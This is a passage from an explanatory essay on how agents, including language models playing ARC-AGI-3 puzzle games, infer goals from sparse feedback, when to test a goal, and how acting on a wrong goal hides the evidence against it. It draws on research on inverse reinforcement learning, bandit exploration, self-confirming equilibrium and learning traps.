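The remaining ambiguity can become harmful when the environment changes. Most kinds of evidence in the table are enough to find the best policy in the environment they came from. But Skalse and colleagues prove that if a learner infers rewards from behaviour in one environment and the same moves have different effects in another, the inferred rewards for those moves could be almost anything. The proof relies on rewards that depend on where a move leads. An outcome that was impossible in the first environment could have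 any reward without affecting the behaviour there. An agent may therefore infer a goal that is good enough for one level but fail when it pursues that goal on the next.

### Armstrong and Mindermann's argument

Most of these results assume that the observed agent is good at getting what it wants, or bad at it in a known way. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can infer without that assumption. They describe an agent as a reward function R plus a planner p, which turns the reward function into a policy and contains all the agent's skill and all its errors. The observer knows the policy π completely and looks for a pair that would produce it, so that p(R) = π. Their argument has four premises:

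1. Every reward function fits the behaviour, if combined with a suitable planner.
2. Some absurd pairs are about as simple as any pair that fits.
3. Reversing both the reward function and the planner gives a pair that fits equally well and is about equally simple.
4. The pair that people would consider reasonable is more complex than the absurd ones.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) conclude that an observer who prefers the simplest explanation of an agent's behavior will not reliably find its real goal. The observer also needs assumptions about what the agent probably wants or what counts as an error. They call these normative assumptions and show that the observer cannot get them from observation alone.

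The first premise is easy to prove, because one possible planner ignores the reward function and always outputs π. The same planner gives one of the absurd pairs, an agent that wants nothing and follows π anyway. Another is an agent that wants only to do whatever π prescribes at each moment. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Both of these pairs need very little code beyond a program for π. No pair that fits can have a much shorter program, since running its planner on its reward function produces π. The argument assumes a reasonable programming language, because an artificial one could give any chosen pair a very short program.

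Take a skilled agent that wants to win, and reverse both its goal and how it chooses moves. The result is an agent that wants to lose but always picks the worst move for losing. The two agents make exactly the same moves.

The last premise is the weakest, and Armstrong and Mindermann offer it as a conjecture. They argue that a reasonable account of a person has to specify which actions are errors in every situation, and how large those errors are. People's judgements about errors vary between cultures and even with the order of the questions, and nobody has found a simple way to derive these judgements from behaviour.

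The argument assumes that the reasonable pair is more complex than the simplest program for the behaviour, but showing that the pair is complex doesn't establish this. If someone's behaviour really comes from a flawed planner pursuing a goal, the shortest program for the behaviour might run that planner on that goal. The absurd pairs, which have to include the behaviour, would then be slightly longer than the reasonable one. The best reply is that the reasonable pair also determines the size of the person's error in each situation, and the behaviour doesn't obviously contain that information. But a short calculation might extract it, and nobody has proved that no such calculation exists.

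The reversed pair is still a problem for simplicity even if that objection succeeds. An observer can rule out the pair by assuming that agents usually achieve what they want. This assumption is small and nearly always safe, but it is the kind of normative assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann say an observer needs.

Another reply is to penalise slow programs as well as long ones. Armstrong and Mindermann answer that the agent that wants nothing still scores well under this penalty, since it runs about as fast as the policy itself. They are more open to looking inside the agent. In their example, a poker player, Alice, calls a bet with a very strong hand. She may want Bob's money and be judging her chances from the cards, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and have concluded from his confident play that he will win. She calls in both cases, but a different algorithm produces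 the decision. An observer who reads the algorithm still has to know what its parts refer to. Identifying a model's goal from its written reasoning involves a similar difficulty.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, accepted the impossibility result and tested how much a few added assumptions help. They simulated twelve kinds of demonstrator on small grid boards, some short-sighted, some overconfident and some choosing at random, and trained a neural network to imitate how each one planned. They scored the inferred rewards by how much of the maximum true reward an agent could earn by pursuing them. When they assumed that the demonstrator planned the same way on every board and started the network as a near-optimal planner, the agent earned 86% of that maximum on average. Without the near-optimal start, it earned less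 than 3%.

An exact planner that assumed an optimal demonstrator did better than the learned planner on all six demonstrators without random choices, including the biased ones, but it earned only about 9% on two of the noisy ones. Shah and colleagues used only simulated demonstrators, so their results show that such assumptions can work but not that they are true of people.

A player that infers the goal from a level count is better off than Armstrong and Mindermann's observer, because the count comes from the game rather than from a fallible agent, and a single win can rule out many goals. But the player has a similar problem when it interprets its own failures. Its estimate of f is an assumption about its own competence, and it cannot tell from a run of failures whether to revise that estimate or its goal.

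### What reduces the ambiguity

Varied levels separate goals that happened to coincide, such as entering the frame and reaching the corner. Amin and Singh prove that a learner who freely chooses how moves work in each new environment can remove all experimental ambiguity about an optimal agent's rewards, and that the number of environments needed grows only logarithmically. An ARC-AGI-3 player can't choose its levels, so it depends on the designers to separate the goals. If the observed agent is irrational, the absurd explanations can fit its behaviour in every environment, so variety may not rule them out.

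A failure is more informative when the agent can rule out poor execution. An agent that has checked that no dots remain might set f at 2%, and a single failure would then lower its probability for A from 0.6 to 0.03. An attempt that stops halfway provides almost no evidence about the goal.

The same principle applies to learning from other agents' imperfect play. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) keep every reward function under which each demonstrator falls short of the best possible result by no more than a stated amount. Adding a demonstrator never enlarges this set, and is certain to shrink it if the demonstrator tries enough that earlier ones did not and the stated shortfall is small enough. With sufficiently varied demonstrators, the method can work even if none of them is close to optimal. But someone has to supply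 the limit on each demonstrator's shortfall, and uninformative reward functions, such as one that rewards everything equally, can remain in the set.

Prior knowledge can favour some goals before the first move. Ramachandran and Amir combine it with an expert's actions to give each possible reward function a probability, instead of choosing one. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) deals with rewards that may change over time and narrows the candidates by assuming, for example, that the rewards change rarely. The designers of ARC-AGI-3 left out many familiar clues, so a player has less prior knowledge to draw on, and that knowledge can mislead it, as when a model mistakes a new game for Tetris. The agent in the worked example has divided all its confidence among A, B and C, so if the real goal is a fourth one, applying Bayes' rule will only shift confidence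 among the three wrong goals.

The clearest difference between a player and an observer is that a player can experiment. It can choose a move that would have different results under different candidate goals. If it enters the frame with a dot left on the board and the level ends, it can discard every goal that requires clearing the dots first. Experiments use up moves, and they don't always make an agent more certain. When the agent in *Explore Before You Solve* tried its first move in r11l, its uncertainty score rose from 0.38 to 0.83. The score is crude, because it is based on how much the model wrote about what it didn't know. But a rise can be a sign of progress if the agent had overlooked some possibilities.

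## When settling on a goal early is reasonable and when it is a mistake

Testing a goal uses up moves, so an agent should sometimes skip the test and act on its best guess. The choice depends on how confident the agent is and how bad a wrong guess would be.

In decision theory, committing to a goal is one more choice under uncertainty. The Bayes-adaptive formulation counts the agent's beliefs about the goal as part of its situation, alongside the state of the board. Let V(b) be the smallest number of further actions the agent can expect to need when it holds beliefs b. Then

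V(b) = the minimum, over possible next steps, of (actions the step uses + average of V(b′))

where b′ is what the agent would believe after seeing the result of the step. A test brings the agent no closer to finishing the level, but it can pay for itself if the agent needs far fewer actions once it knows the answer. The average saving is the value of the information, and a test is worth doing when it costs less than that.

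### A 20-action example

Suppose an agent in the small game again considers A ("clear the dots"), B ("enter the frame") and C ("stand on the white tile"), with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Pursuing any of them takes 20 actions, and only the right one ends the level. The agent can also spend 5 actions on a test that reveals the goal. If it skips the test and tries the goals in order of probability, it needs 20 actions when A is right, 40 when B is right and 60 when C is right:

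0.6 × 20 + 0.3 × 40 + 0.1 × 60 = 30 actions on average

The agent should test first, because the test takes 5 actions and skipping it would waste an average of 10 on wrong goals. With the test, the total is always 5 + 20 = 25 actions.

A more confident agent should not test first. With probabilities of 0.9, 0.07 and 0.03, trying the goals in order takes 22.6 actions on average, while testing first still takes 25. Trying A first and running the test only if A fails is slightly better, averaging 22.5 actions.

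These figures assume that the agent drops a goal as soon as it fails. An agent that cannot switch never finishes the level if its first choice is wrong, which happens in 40% of cases with the first set of probabilities and 10% with the second. Even a small delay in switching matters:

| Probabilities of A, B and C | Test first | Try in order | Try in order, repeating each failed pursuit once | Failure rate if the agent can't switch |
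|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 25 | 30 | 40 | 40% |
| 0.9, 0.07, 0.03 | 25 | 22.6 | 25.2 | 10% |

An agent that is 90% sure of its goal should skip the test only if it gives up a wrong goal promptly. If it repeats each failed pursuit even once, testing is the better choice. For an agent that can't switch goals at all, the test takes 5 actions and prevents a failure one time in ten, so it is worthwhile whenever failing the level is worse than taking 50 extra actions.

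The example makes testing look easier than it sometimes is, because quick, conclusive tests are not always available. The agent may have to open the corridor and enter the frame to find out whether doing so ends the level, and that test takes as much effort as pursuing the goal.

*Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (2026) studies how many steps of a plan a language model should commit to before checking the results, using text-based navigation and object-handling tasks. Committing to more steps reduces the number of calls to the model but risks failed actions if an assumption is wrong. The paper similarly recommends long commitments in familiar settings where little is at stake, and short ones in unfamiliar settings where errors have serious consequences. An ARC-AGI-3 game is unfamiliar by design, but a mistake there often wastes only some moves.

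### How an efficiency score changes the choice

The ARC-AGI-3 score squares the ratio of human actions to agent actions, so gambling on a goal without testing can raise an agent's average score even when it takes more actions on average. Suppose the human baseline for the level is 20 actions, and the three possible goals have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. An agent that tests first takes 25 actions and scores 64%. An agent that tries the goals in order scores 100%, 25% or 11%, depending on which goal is right. It averages 69%, although it uses five more actions on average. Compared with testing first, it gains 36 points in the 60% of cases where the first goal is right, which slightly outweighs the 39 or 53 points it loses in the others.

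The result depends on what the human players did, since they had to work out the goal too. If the median player also spent 5 actions on a test, the baseline is 25 actions. An agent that tests first would then score 100%, and one that tries the goals in order would average 82%. So exploration lowers the score only when the agent explores more than people do.

Gambling on an untested goal also looks worse over a whole game than on one level, because an agent that gets stuck scores nothing on later levels. Suppose a six-level game with a baseline of 20 actions poses the same choice afresh on each level. An agent that can't switch goals and guesses right 90% of the time averages 64%, about the same as one that tests every time. If it guesses right 60% of the time, it averages 15%. Real levels share rules, so a test on an early level can also save actions later. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) takes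 this idea furthest by having an agent explore before it receives any task, then act on a written summary of what it found.

*Explore Before You Solve* tries to measure the value of exploration under this score. Its appendix describes a toy problem with two equally likely goals and a single action that reveals the right one. If the right plan takes 5 actions and a wrong one wastes 100, guessing uses 52.5 actions on average and testing first uses 6. Testing has this advantage almost entirely because a wrong plan is assumed to waste so many actions.

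The paper's experiments use an agent that explores for a set number of actions before it plans. The agent runs on a very small language model, with half a billion parameters. On five public games, it scored 53% with one exploratory action, 26% with three and 53% with five. It scored zero with none, but only because the planning software does not act without a hypothesis. A model three times as large scored 26% with no exploratory actions and zero with one. On all 25 public games, the small model scored 21% with either one or five exploratory actions. It scored 39% with ReAct, a common design in which the agent alternates between reasoning and acting, but there it had up to 50 actions to explore with.

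These results are too unreliable to show how much an agent should explore. Solving any one of the five games is worth 26 points, so one lucky action can reverse a comparison. The wins on ft09 are also suspect, because the software logged an error just before them and the author could not confirm what caused the wins. The author says the agent did not exploit the fault that produces unearned wins.

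### Why a perfect learner can settle on the wrong option

Even an agent that weighs every test correctly will sometimes stop learning too soon. *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* (Rothschild, 1974) considers a shop that can charge either of two prices and doesn't know how likely customers are to buy at each. This is a bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs and sees only the payoff of the option it chose. Rothschild showed that a shop that values present profits above future ones may end up charging the worse price forever, even if it follows the best possible policy.

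In a simplified version, an agent chooses each round between a familiar option that gives a reward half the time and a new one that gives the same reward either 80% or 20% of the time, with equal probability. Each round of delay reduces a reward's value by 10%. The agent's best policy is to try the new option and abandon it once failures outnumber successes by two. By then, the chance that the new option is the good one is only 6%, and trying it again is worth less on average than returning to the familiar one.

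Even if the new option is better, the agent has a 1 in 16 chance of abandoning it after a run of bad luck. It then never discovers its mistake, because the familiar option's payoffs provide no information about the new one. More patient agents would try the new option for longer and make this mistake less often. In a game with a limited number of moves, having more moves left has a similar effect to being more patient, so an agent has less reason to test a new goal near the end.

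An agent like this has ended up with the wrong option without making a mistake. It isn't locked in as defined earlier, because looking for evidence against its choice is no longer worth the effort. A researcher therefore can't conclude from one wrong commitment that an agent committed too early. It is more useful to compare how often the agent gets stuck with how often a good learning algorithm does on the same problem.

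### Language models that stop exploring

*Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on repeated choices among five buttons. One button paid off 60% of the time and each of the others 40%. With the basic prompt, GPT-4 played 10 runs of 100 rounds, and in 5 of them it never chose the best button in the second half. Two standard bandit algorithms did this in 1% and 2% of runs. In runs of 500 rounds, GPT-4 permanently stopped choosing the best button more than 60% of the time.

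Only GPT-4 explored well, and with only one prompt, in which the researchers hinted that it should explore, let it reason before answering and gave it the average payoff of each button so far. When they replaced the averages with the raw history, GPT-4 again sometimes abandoned the best button. With two other prompts, which asked for a probability for each button instead of a choice, GPT-4 failed in the opposite way, choosing all the buttons about equally often and never settling on one.

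These models are now several generations old. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) looked more closely at why such models fail, using Google's Gemma 2 in three sizes. Given ten options and 50 rounds, the smallest model tried an average of four options and the two larger ones 6.5. The models tried almost nothing new after the first ten rounds and mostly repeated whichever option had given the highest reward so far.

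A model may fail to explore even when it can explain why it should. The researchers asked the largest model to work through UCB, a bandit algorithm that favours options with a high average payoff but adds a bonus for those the agent has rarely tried. The model identified the option the algorithm would choose in 87% of cases. In those cases, it took that option only 21% of the time and took the best option it had already tried 58% of the time.

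When Schmied and colleagues made the model try every option once at the start, it performed almost as well as UCB, which suggests that it could use information well but didn't gather enough on its own. Reinforcement learning on bandit problems with ordinary rewards raised the share of options that the smallest model tried by 12 percentage points. Adding a reward for trying each new option during training raised the share further, from about 50% to 70%.

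Later studies found similar behaviour in newer models and less artificial tasks. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), an agent passed each of 50 tasks to one of two other agents, one of which was better. Over 30 runs, the language models typically settled on one partner within a few rounds, often the worse one. The UCB algorithm usually found the better partner and still tried the other occasionally.

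*Failing to Explore* (JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on tasks with deliberate traps. In one, the agent searches a tree of hidden rewards, where some branches give high rewards at first and then level off, while others start low and end high. With 48 queries, GPT-5 found 63% of the maximum reward, while a simple rule of a few lines of code found 96%. When the researchers split the 48 queries into four separate runs and kept the best result, GPT-5 reached 94%. Splitting helps an agent that gets stuck on the first branch it tries, because each new run gives it another chance to start on a good one. It can't help an agent that already explores as well as possible, since a single run could make all the same queries.

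Splitting made little difference to GPT-5 on the other two tasks. The researchers ran GPT-5 only with minimal reasoning, so their results don't show how a frontier model would do with time to think. However, more reasoning did not reliably help the smaller models. On the tree task, GPT-5 mini fell from 64% to 54% when allowed to reason for longer.

All these experiments measure only part of the problem of finding a goal, because the agent knows that it should maximize reward and gets some feedback after every choice. A player of ARC-AGI-3 has neither advantage, so ending exploration too soon could do more harm there. But the experiments also reward exploration that an ARC-AGI-3 player may not need, since the look of a board often rules out most goals before the first move.

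### Requests that arrive in pieces

An agent can also commit too early to an idea of what a person wants. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, split 600 complete requests into pieces and had a simulated user reveal them one at a time. In one conversation, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight. The user mentions only later that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, needs 60 and loses 2 to melting every 15 minutes, so a model that answers at once has to invent those numbers.

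Across 15 models and six kinds of task, performance was on average 39% lower when the request arrived in pieces over a conversation than when it was given all at once. The models kept 95% of their performance when they received all the pieces in one message, so rewording was not the main cause of the drop. Their best results fell by 16%, while the gap between their best and worst results on the same request more than doubled. The models could often still do the task, but much depended on how the conversation went.

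On the coding and mathematics tasks, models that first attempted an answer in the opening fifth of the conversation scored 31 on average, compared with 64 for those that waited until the last fifth. This doesn't prove that waiting would have helped, since models may answer early on different kinds of problems. In a more informative test, the user repeated every piece of the request at the end. This raised GPT-4o's score from 59 to 77, but it scored 93 when it got the complete request at the start. The model had all the information in both cases, so something in the earlier conversation still lowered its score.

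*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) argues that early assumptions are not always errors. A tentative answer can be an easy way to test an assumption, because a person who sees a wrong one will usually correct it. The simulated user never corrected wrong assumptions and only supplied the next piece of the request, which models often treated as confirmation. This is a good objection, since guessing early is more reasonable when someone will point out a mistake. It doesn't fully explain why GPT-4o still did worse after receiving the whole request again, although repeating a request doesn't tell the model which assumption was wrong.

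The habit seems at least partly trainable. *Found in Conversation* (2026) trained five models to wait for missing information and then answer as they would have answered the complete request. The paper concludes that this can largely close the gap, though each task had only about 100 test requests. Longer reasoning seems to help less. It brought only small gains in *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), a test of long conversations in which models kept producing executable output before the necessary conditions were met.

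### When a familiar idea helps

Committing to a goal early often works because first guesses are often good. People and models both draw on games they already know, and a correct analogy can save many moves. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) measured how this prior knowledge can help or hurt by giving the options in a bandit problem meaningful names. The three options had average payoffs of 75, 50 and 25. The helpful version named them "Highest", "Intermediate" and "Lowest", the misleading version swapped "Highest" and "Lowest", and a third version used random strings.

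The table gives each model's regret when the payoffs did not vary randomly. Regret is 0 for an agent that always chooses the best option and 1 for one that always chooses the worst.

| Model | Helpful names | Random strings | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.79 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.27 |

The UCB algorithm, which ignores the options' names, had a regret of 0.15. With helpful names, Qwen and OLMo easily beat it by choosing the best option immediately. With misleading names they did far worse, although trying each option once would have shown them that the names were misleading. In a version about recommending clothes, OLMo chose the worst option in every round.

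Gemini mostly explored regardless of the names. The main exception was when the clothing names drew on knowledge of the world, such as what suits a climate. Its regret was then 0.07 when the names helped and 0.56 when they misled. Austin and colleagues suggest that Gemini may rely more on such associations as tasks get harder. They ran each condition only ten times, so the large differences are more reliable than the small ones.

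Models were also much more likely to try something else after a negative reward than after a positive one, even when the ranking of the options was the same. A level count that stays at zero is not a negative reward, so it may be less likely than a penalty to make an agent try something else.

Austin and colleagues also tried warning the models that names might be misleading. The warning usually reduced regret when the names were misleading and increased it when they were helpful, though the size of the effect varied widely between models and tasks. So whether to warn an agent against trusting its first idea depends on how often its first ideas are right in the environments where it will work.

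## How acting on a wrong goal hides the evidence against it

An agent's goal determines its actions, and its actions determine what it sees. An agent that believes it must clear the yellow dots walks from dot to dot. It sees dots vanish and learns the quickest routes between them, but it doesn't find out what happens when the blue square enters the red frame with dots still on the board. Although what it learns about dots is true, it never reaches the cases where its goal would fail. In this cycle, the wrong-goal loop, the agent has no reason to drop its goal, so it goes on collecting dots.

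Sparse feedback would leave the goal ambiguous even if someone else chose the agent's moves. In a wrong-goal loop, the agent's own choices keep it from seeing evidence that its goal is wrong, so more experience of the same kind doesn't help.

### Beliefs that are right about everything the agent sees

Economists have a precise version of this idea. Levine and Fudenberg (1993), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, describe players who each make the best choice given their beliefs about the others. These beliefs are correct about everything that happens in play, but may be wrong about how the others would respond to moves that nobody makes. The players never see anything that contradicts their beliefs, however often they repeat the game. Fudenberg and Levine (2009), in *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique*, call these untested false beliefs "superstitions".

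In a small example, Anna can take $2 or pass the decision to Ben. If she passes, Ben can cooperate, which gives them $3 each, or walk away with $1 and leave Anna nothing. Ben would cooperate, but Anna doesn't know this. Let q be the probability she assigns to Ben walking away. She expects 3(1 − q) dollars from passing, so if q is above 1/3, she takes the $2 and never learns what Ben would have done. After 1,000 rounds, she has predicted every payment correctly, q has not changed, and she has earned $1,000 less than she could have.

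This is a self-confirming equilibrium because Anna's choice only has to be the best response to what she believes Ben would do. It is not a Nash equilibrium, the standard concept in game theory, because that would require her choice to be the best response to what Ben would actually do.

Anna's choice is best for a single round, but testing her belief may be better if she expects to play many more. If Ben always does the same thing, she can learn what it is by passing once. This test costs her 3q − 1 dollars on average and has a 1 − q chance of earning her an extra dollar in every later round.

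| Anna's belief that Ben will walk away (q) | Average cost of passing once | Later rounds needed to make it worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $0.50 | more than 1 |
| 0.9 | $1.70 | more than 17 |
| 0.99 | $1.97 | more than 197 |

A player that plans ahead would test a weak superstition almost immediately, but even a player that values information correctly can hold a strong one throughout a long game.

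Anna might also correct her belief by reasoning. *Payoff Information and Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine, 1999) refines self-confirming equilibrium by letting players use information about payoffs. If Anna knew that Ben gets $3 for cooperating and $1 for walking away, she could work out that he would cooperate. The closest equivalent for a player of ARC-AGI-3 is to ask why the designers put a red frame on the board.

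The dot collector fits the definition only until it clears the board and the level doesn't end. To keep its goal after that, it has to explain the failure some other way.

### A language model that misjudges its opponent

In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) studied how a language model's beliefs about an opponent develop over a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing.

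The model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a mid-sized reasoning model. It played 250 games of 30 rounds. In each round it saw the payoffs, the last ten rounds and a note that the game had a 70% chance of continuing. The researchers did not tell it which of five fixed strategies its opponent was using. One opponent chose at random, and the table shows how the other four respond to a steady player.

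| Opponent's strategy | If the model always cooperates | If the model always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| Tit-for-tat (copy the model's last move) | Cooperates | Cooperates once, then defects |
| Grim (cooperate until the model defects, then always defect) | Cooperates | Cooperates once, then defects |
| Always defect | Defects | Defects |

A model that always cooperates cannot tell the first three opponents apart. To do so, it has to defect at least once, and the consequences depend on the opponent. An opponent that always cooperates will keep cooperating however often the model defects, so the best policy against it is to defect every time. Tit-for-tat retaliates but returns to cooperation when the model does. A grim opponent never cooperates again after a single defection.

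When a model always defects, tit-for-tat and grim also defect in every round after the first. From then on, they look the same to the model as an opponent that always defects, and it has no apparent reason to try cooperating.

To track the model's beliefs, the researchers split its reasoning into sentences. After each sentence, they asked it multiple-choice questions about who the opponent was and what the opponent would do next, and recorded the probability it gave each answer. Against the opponent that always cooperates, the model gave the right answer an average probability of 0.65 in the first ten rounds and about 1.0 in the last ten. Against tit-for-tat, this probability fell from 0.56 to 0.43, and the model increasingly mistook the opponent for one that always defects. The model's own probability of defecting rose from 0.55 to 0.73, although the best response to tit-for-tat is to cooperate.

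In 94.6% of the tit-for-tat rounds where the model settled on the wrong opponent, it had identified the right one earlier in the same round's reasoning. In round 17 of one game, it raised the possibility of tit-for-tat, but soon fixated on the idea that the opponent was trying to punish or exploit it, and defected. Reasoning made the model more likely to choose the best action against the other four opponents, but reduced that probability from 0.71 to 0.35 against tit-for-tat.

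The model could have tested its opponent by cooperating once during a run of mutual defection. Tit-for-tat would cooperate in the next round, and an opponent that always defects would not. If the model defects in that next round, and then cooperates for the rest of the game if the opponent cooperated, the test gains about 3.6 points on average against tit-for-tat and loses 1 point against an opponent that always defects, given a 70% chance of each further round. If those are the only two possible opponents, the test is worthwhile whenever the model thinks tit-for-tat is more than about 22% likely. The average of 0.43 is well above that, but it combines games where the model recognised tit-for-tat with games where it did not. In the second group, the model may have been too sure of its mistaken belief about the opponent for the test to seem worthwhile.

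The model's error came partly from limited evidence. After ten rounds of mutual defection, its ten-round history looks the same whether the opponent is playing tit-for-tat or always defecting. Tirapongprasert and colleagues acknowledge that assigning a low probability to the opponent's actual strategy is not always a reasoning mistake. They describe premature commitment as self-reinforcing, which fits the structure of the game and the trend over the rounds. But they tested only one model and did not make it cooperate to see whether it would recover. The model was also told its goal, so it was wrong about its opponent, not about what counts as success.

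### When trying the goal can refute it

*On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task* (Wason, 1960) is a classic study of how people choose tests. Wason told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a simple rule, and asked them to discover it by proposing other sets of three. He told them whether each set fitted, and they announced the rule when they felt highly confident. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Many students guessed a narrower rule, such as "increasing by two", and tried sets like 8, 10, 12. The answer was always yes, because those sets were also in increasing order.

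Six students were right the first time they announced a rule, 22 were wrong, and one never announced a rule. The six had tried an average of 8 sets, and the 22 only 3.7. The successful students had also proposed more sets that conflicted with their stated ideas than agreed with them, while the others had proposed about one conflicting set for every four that agreed.

To eliminate a rule that is too narrow, a student has to get a "yes" for a set that the rule excludes. For "increasing by two", 1, 2, 3 is such a set. A "no" for 6, 4, 2 would not have eliminated the rule, because "increasing by two" predicts that answer too.

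It may seem to follow that an agent should mostly test cases where it expects to fail. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, showed that this is often bad advice. They use the term "positive test strategy" for the habit of testing cases where the hypothesis predicts success. Whether such a test can refute the hypothesis depends on how the hypothesis is wrong. In the small game, where the true goal is to enter the red frame, the possibilities look like this:

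| How the guess is wrong | Example | Can trying the guess refute it? | Can trying something else refute it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too narrow | Enter the frame after clearing the dots | No | Yes |
| Too broad | Reach either the tile or the frame | Yes | No |
| Partly right | Reach the top right corner, where the frame sometimes is | Yes | Yes |
| Entirely wrong | Stand on the white tile | Yes, every time | Yes |

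Wason deliberately built his task so that the obvious guesses would be too narrow. In many other settings, the thing people are trying to predict is rare and their hypothesis covers about the right number of cases. If both cover a proportion p of all cases, it follows from Klayman and Ha's equations that

chance that a positive test refutes the guess / chance that any other test does = (1 − p) / p

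Suppose 10 of 1,000 possible positions end a level. An agent has a guess that also fits 10 positions, but only 4 of those end the level. If the agent tries a position that fits its guess, it has a 60% chance of discovering that the guess is wrong. If it tries one of the other 990, the chance is only 0.6%, because just 6 of them end the level.

Finishing a level is rare, so pursuing the suspected goal is often the best test an agent has. An agent's habit of testing actions it expects to succeed therefore isn't enough to explain lock-in. This habit becomes a problem when the agent's guess is too narrow, or when the agent doesn't complete the attempt or doesn't accept the result.

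### How avoiding an option protects a false belief

Testing a belief is also harder when the test is a decision with something at stake. Klayman and Ha discuss a university panel that admits only the applicants it expects to do well. The panel can notice and correct its mistakes about the applicants it admits, but it can't find out which of the rejected applicants would have succeeded. To do that, it would have to admit people it expects to fail, which would lower the average quality of its students if its judgement is any good.

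Rich and Gureckis (2018), in *The limits of learning*, call a stable false belief that forms and persists despite extensive experience a "learning trap". Their earlier paper, *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It* (2015), shows how avoidance can create one. In its experiment, 101 people played beekeepers. Each hive held one variety of cartoon bee, and varieties differed in their legs, wings, body pattern and antennae. Harvesting from a friendly variety earned 2 cents, while a dangerous one cost 10 cents. A variety was dangerous only if it had a particular combination of two features, such as two legs and single wings, so three quarters of the varieties were friendly.

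One group saw the outcome only when they chose to harvest. The other group also learned what would have happened if they had harvested the hives they avoided. After 64 hives, everyone took a test without feedback. The group that had seen every outcome chose correctly 81.5% of the time, compared with 71.5% for the group that had seen only the outcomes of its own harvests.

People in the less accurate group were more likely to follow a rule based on one feature, such as "avoid bees with two legs". This rule appears to work because it protects the beekeeper from every dangerous bee. But it also makes the beekeeper avoid harmless bees with two legs, and so never find out that they are harmless. A beekeeper who wrongly trusts a dangerous bee soon gets stung, which corrects the mistake. Avoiding harmless bees did little harm in this experiment, since the two groups did not differ significantly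 in the points they earned on the test.

A computer simulation in the same paper helps separate the effect of selected evidence from that of scarce evidence. A simulated learner that saw only the outcomes of its own harvests developed the bias, while one that saw just as many outcomes, but on randomly chosen trials, did not.

An agent in the small game could get stuck in the same way if it lost a few moves near the red frame and decided that the frame was dangerous. It would then avoid the only place where it could find out that it was wrong.

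### What would break the loop

The dot collector's loop can begin with a test that cannot fail, since dots vanish whether or not they matter to the goal. Opus 4.7 may have relied on a similar test on cn04, where it misread the top row of the screen as a sign of progress. To break this part of the loop, the agent has to try an action whose result depends on which goal is right, such as entering the frame with a dot left on the board.

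A real success can also support a false goal if the agent credits the wrong cause. A player that clears the dots and then enters the frame may believe that both were necessary, just as Wason's students thought the numbers had to rise by two when any rising sequence fit the rule. Winning again in the same way adds no information. The player needs to try one step without the other and see whether it still wins. Bad outcomes can mislead an agent too. In the tit-for-tat games, the opponent defected because the model had done so, but the model often took this as evidence that the opponent always defects. Cooperating once would have revealed the real cause, because the opponent would have cooperated in the next round.

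Once the board is clear and the level count is still zero, the dot collector can keep its goal only by blaming its execution, such as taking the dots in the wrong order or too slowly. Wason compares this kind of excuse to belief in a magic spell, which "would have worked, if only it had been pronounced correctly". He was describing students who announced the same wrong rule again in different words. One said that the middle number was the average of the other two. When he told her this was wrong, she tried three more sets and announced an equivalent rule, that the difference between the first two numbers, added to the second, gives the third.

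As the earlier arithmetic showed, this excuse no longer holds when the agent fails after an attempt it knows it carried out properly. The agent should decide what a proper attempt requires before it sees the result, because afterwards it can nearly always find something it might have done differently. Each new excuse also makes the goal more specific, for example by changing "clear the dots" to "clear the dots from left to right". The agent can then keep trying new versions for as long as it can think of them.

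### Whether variation breaks the loop by itself

An objection to this account is that such loops need an unusually stable world. In a world with some randomness, or in a game with changing levels, the agent should eventually run into the cases it has been avoiding, though whether it does depends on what varies.

Random outcomes seem to help little. *Learning traps lead to change blindness in dynamic environments* (Lee, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports that Rich and Gureckis tried to prevent the trap by adding randomness to the outcomes, making individual bees more distinctive or hiding some of their features. None of these changes reduced it. Randomness in outcomes doesn't lead a learner to approach the bees it avoids, and it can let the learner dismiss any surprising result as bad luck.

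Random actions are more promising because they change what the agent sees. Liquin and Gopnik found that children explored more than adults in a task of this kind and learned its structure better. But occasional random moves help only if a few of them are enough to reach the informative case. A beekeeper can discover a harmless bee with one impulsive harvest, but an agent in a maze may need to take five particular steps in a row that its plan never includes. If it makes one move in ten at random, choosing among four arrow keys, its chance of taking those five steps on any given try is (0.1 × 0.25)⁵, or about 1 in 100 million.

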